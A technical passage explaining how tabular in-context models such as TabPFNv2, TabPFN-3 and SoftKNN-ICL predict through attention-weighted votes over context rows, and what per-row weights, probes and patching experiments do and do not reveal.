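Head 2 matters most on both tasks, but at opposite ends of the network. Gupta and colleagues tentatively attribute the shift to task complexity, and note that two datasets can't establish a general pattern. On the squared sum, head 2 also has an effect of 0.066 at layer 0, so comparing only the peak layers overstates the shift.

The most useful intervention result for the vote is that removing head 0 at layer 0 has almost no effect, even though its attention is about as concentrated as head 2's. So although TabPFNv2's attention is sharpest at layer 9, that alone is not evidence that the model depends on attention there.

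Restoring a whole layer recovered about 100% of the prediction at every depth. As before, this result is nearly automatic, though Gupta and colleagues take it as a sign that the information is widely distributed. Patching smaller parts was more informative. When they corrupted $b$ in $a\cdot b+c$ and then restored one token's feature-attention output at a time, restoring the token for $b$ worked best in the early layers. By layer 17, restoring the label token alone recovered about 100%, so the information had moved from the feature cell to the label cell.

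They also tried to steer the model. They averaged its hidden vectors over rows with the target $a\cdot b+c$, subtracted the average for the same rows with $b$ set to zero, and added multiples of the difference to the layer-0 vectors of new rows. A direction found this way can often switch on a behaviour in language models, but here it reduced the error by 0.0%, no better than a random direction. Estimates of the direction from two separate sets of rows had a cosine similarity of 0.71, so it was not just noise, but averaging over rows had shrunk it about 300-fold.

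Gupta and colleagues conclude that TabPFN-2.5 uses attention to work out the relationship between columns afresh from each table, and has no fixed direction that stands for "multiply". That is plausible, but the test could hardly have come out differently, and a model with a fixed internal switch for multiplication might have failed it too. Since $a$ and $b$ vary independently around zero, $a\cdot b$ is positive on half the rows and negative on the other half, so its effects largely cancel in the average. Adding one fixed vector to every row also can't easily supply a correction that differs from row to row.

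## Models whose output is a vote by design

The layer-9 vote in TabPFNv2 only approximates the model's output. TabPFN-3, which Prior Labs released in May 2026, computes its class probabilities by a vote over the context rows, so the vote matches the prediction by construction. It is less clear how much the weights in that vote explain the prediction.

### The decoder step by step

TabPFN-3 is structured much like TabICLv2. It compresses each row into a vector of 512 numbers and passes these vectors through 24 in-context blocks. TabPFN models up to version 2.6 fed the query row's final vector to a small MLP with a fixed number of outputs. In TabPFN-3, Prior Labs replaced this MLP with one more attention step, the many-class decoder.

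One learned matrix turns the context rows' final vectors into keys, and another turns the query row's final vector into queries. The values are the one-hot labels, with a 1 for the row's class and 0 elsewhere. According to Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) in *When Does Depth Help?*, the decoder has six heads, each comparing vectors of 64 numbers. Each head adds up its attention to the rows of each class, and the average over the heads gives the class probabilities. The formula matches TabPFNv2's readout rule, except that it uses the decoder's own attention weights and no later layer can change the balance between the classes. The decoder also rescales the query vectors according to the number of context rows, as TabICLv2 does, to counter attention fading.

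Finally, the decoder takes the logarithm of each class's vote $p_c$ to get logits, the unnormalised scores that classifiers usually output. Applying a softmax to these logits recovers the votes, because $e^{\log p_c}=p_c$ and the votes sum to one. A class with no votes would have a logit of minus infinity, so the decoder first clips very small votes to a minimum value.

Averaging over heads limits how much they can disagree when the model is confident. For a class to get a probability of 0.95, the six heads can put at most 0.30 of their total weight of 6 on rows of other classes. In TabPFNv2, some layer-9 heads vote against the model's own prediction, but later layers can still turn their output into support for it. A TabPFN-3 decoder head that voted against the prediction would lower the model's confidence.

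Biloš and colleagues found that a vote computed from TabICLv2's attention weights predicts the labels very badly, although TabPFN-3 processes rows in a similar way. This is probably because TabPFN-3 was trained to predict through a vote, which shaped its final vectors so that a vote works.

### Why Prior Labs adopted it

An MLP head needs one output for every class it might have to predict. TabICLv2's head has ten. The size of TabPFN-3's decoder depends only on the length of the vectors and the number of heads. Its two matrices contain about 0.4 million of the classifier's 53 million parameters. The model is still limited to 160 classes, mainly because it learned a separate embedding for each class number in pretraining. Prior Labs point out that a higher limit would need few extra parameters, but it would have to be set before pretraining.

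The decoder also does not depend on class order. For fixed hidden vectors, renumbering the classes reorders its outputs without changing their values. But the class embeddings enter the network much earlier, and class 1 has a different embedding from class 2, so renumbering the classes can still change the hidden vectors and therefore the prediction.

Prior Labs credit two earlier models for the idea. One is *EquiTabPFN* (2025), which Arbel, Salinas and Hutter designed to make TabPFN's predictions independent of class order. The other is the soft nearest-neighbour classifier in *In-Context Learning of Soft Nearest Neighbor Classifiers for Intelligible Tabular Machine Learning* (Koshil, Feurer and Eggensperger, 2025). According to Koshil and colleagues, EquiTabPFN uses a similar technique but then passes the combined labels through a nonlinear module, because it was designed mainly for performance.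 Because of this module, which TabPFN-3 lacks, EquiTabPFN's output is not a plain sum of row weights.

TabPFN-3's regression model does not use the decoder. One possible reason is that a vote over context targets can assign probability only to numbers that appear in the table, while a regression model should also be able to predict values between them.

The package's current default model keeps the vote. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), published in September, describes a model that has 220 million parameters and doubles the length of the row vectors. A single set of weights now handles both classification, with a vote over one-hot labels, and regression, with a distribution over fixed bins. PyPI's *TabPFN* page lists TabPFN-3.5 as the default in version 10.2.0, from November 2026, so anyone who installs the package and runs the standard classifier gets a vote. The enterprise edition's fast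 mode does not use a vote, because it converts the model into a compact MLP or a set of trees.

### Listing the rows behind a prediction

In August 2026, Prior Labs' extensions package gained a tool that lists the weight of every context row. Prior Labs' *RelArena-α, KV cache in the API, performance improvements, and more* (2026) recommends it for explaining borderline predictions and investigating unexpected ones. The tool works only with a local copy of the model because the hosted service does not expose the decoder's attention.

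In *See Which Training Rows Drive a TabPFN Prediction*, Kalfon demonstrates the tool on Heart Statlog, a dataset of 270 patients with 13 features and a label for heart disease. Kalfon uses 200 patients as context rows, 111 without the disease and 89 with it, and the other 70 as query rows. The tool returns 200 weights for each query row.

Kalfon then picks the query patient whose vote for heart disease is closest to 50% and lists the ten context patients with the largest weights, along with their age, blood pressure and other features. Kalfon notes that the prediction uses all 200 rows, not only the ten listed, and that a large weight is not evidence about what caused anyone's heart disease.

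The example also draws two maps, one from the original columns and one from the model's final vectors. Each has lines from the query patient to the 20 context patients with the most weight. In the second map, the strongest voters often lie closer to the query patient and the classes are easier to tell apart. But distances on this map differ from those the decoder compares, because the decoder first applies its two learned matrices, while the code for the map averages vectors (apparently over several runs of the model) and then reduces them to two dimensions. For this reason, Kalfon calls the table of weights exact and the maps summaries.

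### What a row's weight means

Each weight gives the exact effect on the prediction of changing one context patient's label inside the decoder while leaving every hidden vector as it is. For example, if a context patient with heart disease has a weight of 0.04, changing that label to healthy lowers the predicted probability of heart disease by 0.04.

Deleting the patient from the table is a different matter. Even if the hidden vectors stayed the same, the other rows' weights would grow so that they again added up to one. With a single head, deleting a row of class $c$ with weight $\alpha$ changes the probability of that class from $p_c$ to

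$$p_c'=\frac{p_c-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

If $p_c$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the new probability is 0.889, a drop of about one percentage point rather than ten. The drop is small because most of the deleted row's weight goes to other rows with the same label.

With several heads, the averaged weights are not enough to calculate even this. In the worked example at the start, with three rows and two heads, row 3 has weights of 0.1 and 0.3, and the vote for A is 0.6. If row 3 is deleted, each head rescales its own remaining weights, so the votes for A become 0.7/0.9 and 0.1/0.7. These average 0.46, which changes the prediction to B. Applying the formula to the averaged weights instead gives a tie at 0.5.

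Deleting the patient would also change the hidden vectors, because that patient influences the vectors of the other context rows and the query row in all 24 in-context blocks and in the earlier layers that process the columns. A row could have almost no weight in the decoder and still matter, for example because it helped the model identify the informative columns. The only reliable way to find the effect of deleting a row is to delete it and run the model again. Doing this for every context row in the heart data would take 200 runs. Kalfon suggests using the weights to find influential examples, but such runs would be needed to show that the rows with large weights have the most influence.

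A more basic problem is that any classifier's output can be written as a vote. Suppose a classifier gives class $c$ a probability of $p_c$, and the table has $n_c$ context rows of that class. If each of these rows gets a weight of $p_c/n_c$, the vote for the class is exactly $p_c$, whatever method produced the probability. TabPFN-3 could do something close to this by working out the class in its 24 blocks and then attending equally to all the rows with that label. The vote would then match the prediction exactly, but the individual rows would not explain it.

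The spread of weights within a class can distinguish this from a real comparison between rows. For a heart patient with a vote of 50%, equal weights within each class would give each healthy context patient about 0.45% and each one with heart disease about 0.56%. If the top row in the list has 0.6%, its rank means little, but if it has 10%, the model has given that patient far more weight than others with the same diagnosis, and it is reasonable to ask what the two patients have in common. Showing each weight next to the average for its class would help.

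Even when the weights are concentrated on a few rows, they don't show why those rows get the most weight. Koshil and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their own model, because the transformer that produces the vectors is still a black box.

### From the vote to the reported probability

The package can adjust the vote before it reports a probability. Kalfon's example turns off two of these adjustments by setting the temperature to 1 and disabling class balancing.

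A temperature $T$ divides the logits, which changes the vote $p_c$ to

$$\tilde p_c=\frac{p_c^{1/T}}{\sum_{c'}p_{c'}^{1/T}}$$

With $T=0.5$, a vote of 0.60 becomes 0.69. The class with the most votes stays the same, but the weights no longer add up to the reported probability.

Class balancing usually divides each class's probability by its share of the context rows, then rescales the results to add up to one. This can change the predicted class. In the heart data, 44.5% of the context patients have the disease. If the vote for heart disease is 0.48, the model predicts that the patient is healthy, but balancing raises the probability to 0.535 and changes the prediction to heart disease. The same would happen with any vote between 0.445 and 0.5.

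Both adjustments multiply the weights of all rows in a class by the same factor, so the order of rows within each class remains valid, but comparing a healthy patient's weight with a sick patient's may not be. The package can also tune its threshold for choosing a class, for instance to improve the F1 score, and the predicted class may then differ from the one with the most votes.

Ensembles are harder to handle. By default, TabPFN-3.5 combines eight runs on differently permuted copies of the table, and each run has its own row weights. If the package averages the probabilities, averaging the row weights gives exactly the same result, because both are sums. If it averages the logits, no simple average of the row weights works. For example, if two runs give a class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the average probability is 0.70, but averaging the logits and then applying a softmax gives 0.75.

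Kalfon's code computes both the votes and the package's own probabilities but does not compare them. Anyone using the tool should compare them, since any difference shows that a later step has changed the vote. A user who needs exact weights can also run a single model instead of an ensemble, though this will probably reduce accuracy somewhat. Koshil and colleagues switched off ensembling in their experiments and note that ensembling would make their model harder to interpret.

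### A model trained as a nearest-neighbour classifier

Koshil and colleagues built their model, SoftKNN-ICL, in order to make predictions easier to understand. It has a 12-layer transformer that turns the context rows and query rows into vectors $E^s$ and $E^q$. A single learned matrix $W$ then compares them:

$$A=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(E^q\,W\,(E^s)^\top\right),\qquad \hat y=A\,Y^s$$

Each row of $A$ contains one query row's weights over the context rows, and $Y^s$ contains the one-hot context labels. The model is trained to predict the query labels through this vote, using cross-entropy (log loss), and the gradient passes through the vote into the transformer. The model therefore learns to produce vectors for which similarity-weighted voting predicts well. An ordinary vote among the $k$ nearest rows could not train a network this way, because choosing the nearest rows is not differentiable.

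They trained the model on 24.6 million synthetic datasets and tested it on 30 real ones with at most 2,000 rows each. In each test, half of the rows served as context. The table gives the mean AUC without ensembling.

| Model | Context rows that vote | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kNN | 1 | 0.750 |
| Ordinary kNN | 5 | 0.827 |
| SoftKNN-ICL | 1 | 0.775 |
| SoftKNN-ICL | 5 | 0.846 |
| SoftKNN-ICL | 10 | 0.861 |
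| SoftKNN-ICL | all | 0.880 |
| Random forest | | 0.871 |
| TabForestPFN | | 0.882 |
| The first TabPFN | | 0.886 |

TabForestPFN is the fairest comparison, because it learned from the same kind of synthetic tables but has an ordinary output head. Predicting through a vote lowers AUC by only about 0.002 relative to it. Koshil and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between SoftKNN-ICL and either TabForestPFN or TabPFN, although a test on 30 datasets would detect only fairly large differences. They state in the abstract that the method does not reduce performance, but the results fit a small loss better than none, and they acknowledge in the limitations that it is not yet as powerful as TabPFN.

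The table's results for votes by only some of the context rows matter to anyone who wants a short explanation. When Koshil and colleagues kept only the ten rows with the most weight, the AUC fell from 0.880 to 0.861, below that of the random forest. So the rows that a top-ten list leaves out contribute noticeably to the predictions. When only one row votes, part of the loss comes from using AUC as the measure, because a single vote can only be 0 or 1 and so ranks the query rows very coarsely.

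On simple two-dimensional datasets, the model relied on a few rows where one class clearly dominated nearby and spread its weight over more rows where the labels were noisy. Under Collins and colleagues' theory, a single attention head should behave this way. The model also tended to choose rows from one class, even when rows of the other class were close. This could mean that it had partly determined the class before comparing rows.

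The single matrix $W$ follows Li and colleagues' proof that a one-layer transformer can learn one-nearest-neighbour prediction in context. The theorem covers a layer like the last step of SoftKNN-ICL, but it assumes random points on a sphere with labels unrelated to their position. In SoftKNN-ICL, a deep transformer produces the points and has already mixed labels into the context rows' vectors. The trained model also isn't a one-nearest-neighbour rule, since its AUC is 0.105 higher when all rows vote than when only the top one does. The theorem therefore doesn't predict how many neighbours a trained tabular model will use.

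Koshil and colleagues' only test of whether people could interpret the model's neighbourhoods was to look at plots of synthetic data. They leave a user study to future work.

### The same decoder at earlier layers

Since TabPFN-3's decoder compares vectors and counts labels, one can also apply it to vectors from blocks before the last. Gong and colleagues did this for all 24 in-context blocks, which they number from 0 to 23, on 272 classification datasets. At each block, they passed the vectors of both the context rows and the query rows through the final decoder, with its weights unchanged.

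This is well defined because every block outputs vectors of 512 numbers and the decoder's matrices don't depend on the layer. The result is always a valid set of probabilities, since the weights add up to one and each falls on a labelled row. Because the same comparison is applied to every layer, any change in the result comes from the vectors. The layer-by-layer votes in TabPFNv2 used each layer's own attention weights, so a poor vote could simply mean that the layer's attention had a different function.

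But an early layer may contain the right information in a form that the final decoder can't use. To test for this, Gong and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to each layer. They trained each one on half of the query rows and tested it on the other half. They didn't use context rows because the vectors for those rows contain the rows' labels. The table shows the mean accuracy over 72 of the datasets.

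| Readout | Layer 2 | Layer 23 | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3's decoder | 80.4% | 87.4% | 7.0 (5.2 to 8.9) |
| Linear classifier fitted to the layer | 82.2% | 85.6% | 3.4 (2.1 to 4.8) |

By layer 2, after three in-context blocks, the decoder is within seven points of its final accuracy. This resembles the gradual improvement of nearest neighbours in TabICLv2, whereas the vote in TabPFNv2 hardly matches the output until layer 9. The preparatory layers in both TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 may already produce vectors that are useful for comparing rows.

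At layer 2, the fitted classifier is 1.8 points more accurate than the decoder, so some of the information there is misaligned with the decoder. Misalignment can't explain the whole improvement, because the fitted classifier also gains 3.4 points with depth. The later blocks must therefore make more of the class information available to a linear classifier.

At layer 23, the fitted classifier is 1.8 points less accurate than the decoder, so it misses some of the information in the vectors. It was trained on the query rows of a single table, while the decoder was trained on a vast number of synthetic tables and can use all the context labels. A better classifier might also find more information at layer 2, so the seven points can't be split exactly into 3.4 for new information and 3.6 for better alignment.

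The probabilities improve even more than the accuracy. The decoder's log loss falls from 0.490 to 0.284 between the two layers, while the fitted classifier's hardly changes. Much of the later computation may therefore transform the vectors so that the decoder's vote gives good probabilities.

Gong and colleagues also trained two probes that have nothing to do with the decoder, a linear one and a small MLP with 64 hidden units. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, are:

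| Part of the network | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 0 to 9 | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| Layers 9 to 17 | +0.9 | +1.5 |
| Layers 17 to 23 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| All layers | +3.3 | +4.7 |

Most of the gain comes in the first ten blocks. After layer 17, neither probe improves much, and the MLP's half-point gain could be due to chance. But the vectors still change a lot after that layer. On the 105 datasets with more than two classes, Gong and colleagues measured how much higher a query row's cosine similarity is to the closest class mean than to the next closest. This margin rises from 0.147 at layer 20 to 0.247 at layer 23. So the last blocks seem to separate the classes without adding much information about which class is right. That separation would help a vote give confident predictions.

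The averages hide large differences between query rows. At layer 9, the decoder already picks the model's final class for 88% of the 105,801 query rows, although some of these predictions change again before the end. To see which rows need more depth, Gong and colleagues compared distances in the input columns:

$$r=\frac{\text{distance to the nearest row of another class}}{\text{distance to the nearest row of the same class}}$$

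When $r$ is below 1, the nearest row has the wrong label, so a one-nearest-neighbour rule on those columns would misclassify the row. The median $r$ is 1.52 for rows whose prediction settles early and 0.81 for the 1% whose prediction changes most. Accuracy also improves more between layers 9 and 23 for rows with low $r$. Depth therefore matters most where plain nearest neighbours fail, which suggests that the extra blocks do more than repeat simple row comparisons.

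Performance fell on average when Gong and colleagues replaced the blocks with repeated copies of a single block, or changed their order. Balef and colleagues' small model did almost as well with one repeated block, but they had trained it that way from the start.

For the row-weight tool, the most important result may be that the vectors keep changing after the predicted class has settled. Gong and colleagues looked at 60 datasets in which most predictions settle by layer 9. For the rows with settled predictions, about 69% of the total movement of the vectors came after that layer, and 44% came in the last six steps between layers. The final weights compare the vectors after all this movement, so the rows at the top of the list may not be the ones that would have ranked highest when the class settled. Computing the weights at every layer would show whether the same rows stay at the top. If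 they do, the list is better evidence about how the model reached its prediction, but if the rows change while the class stays the same, the list mainly describes the last few blocks.
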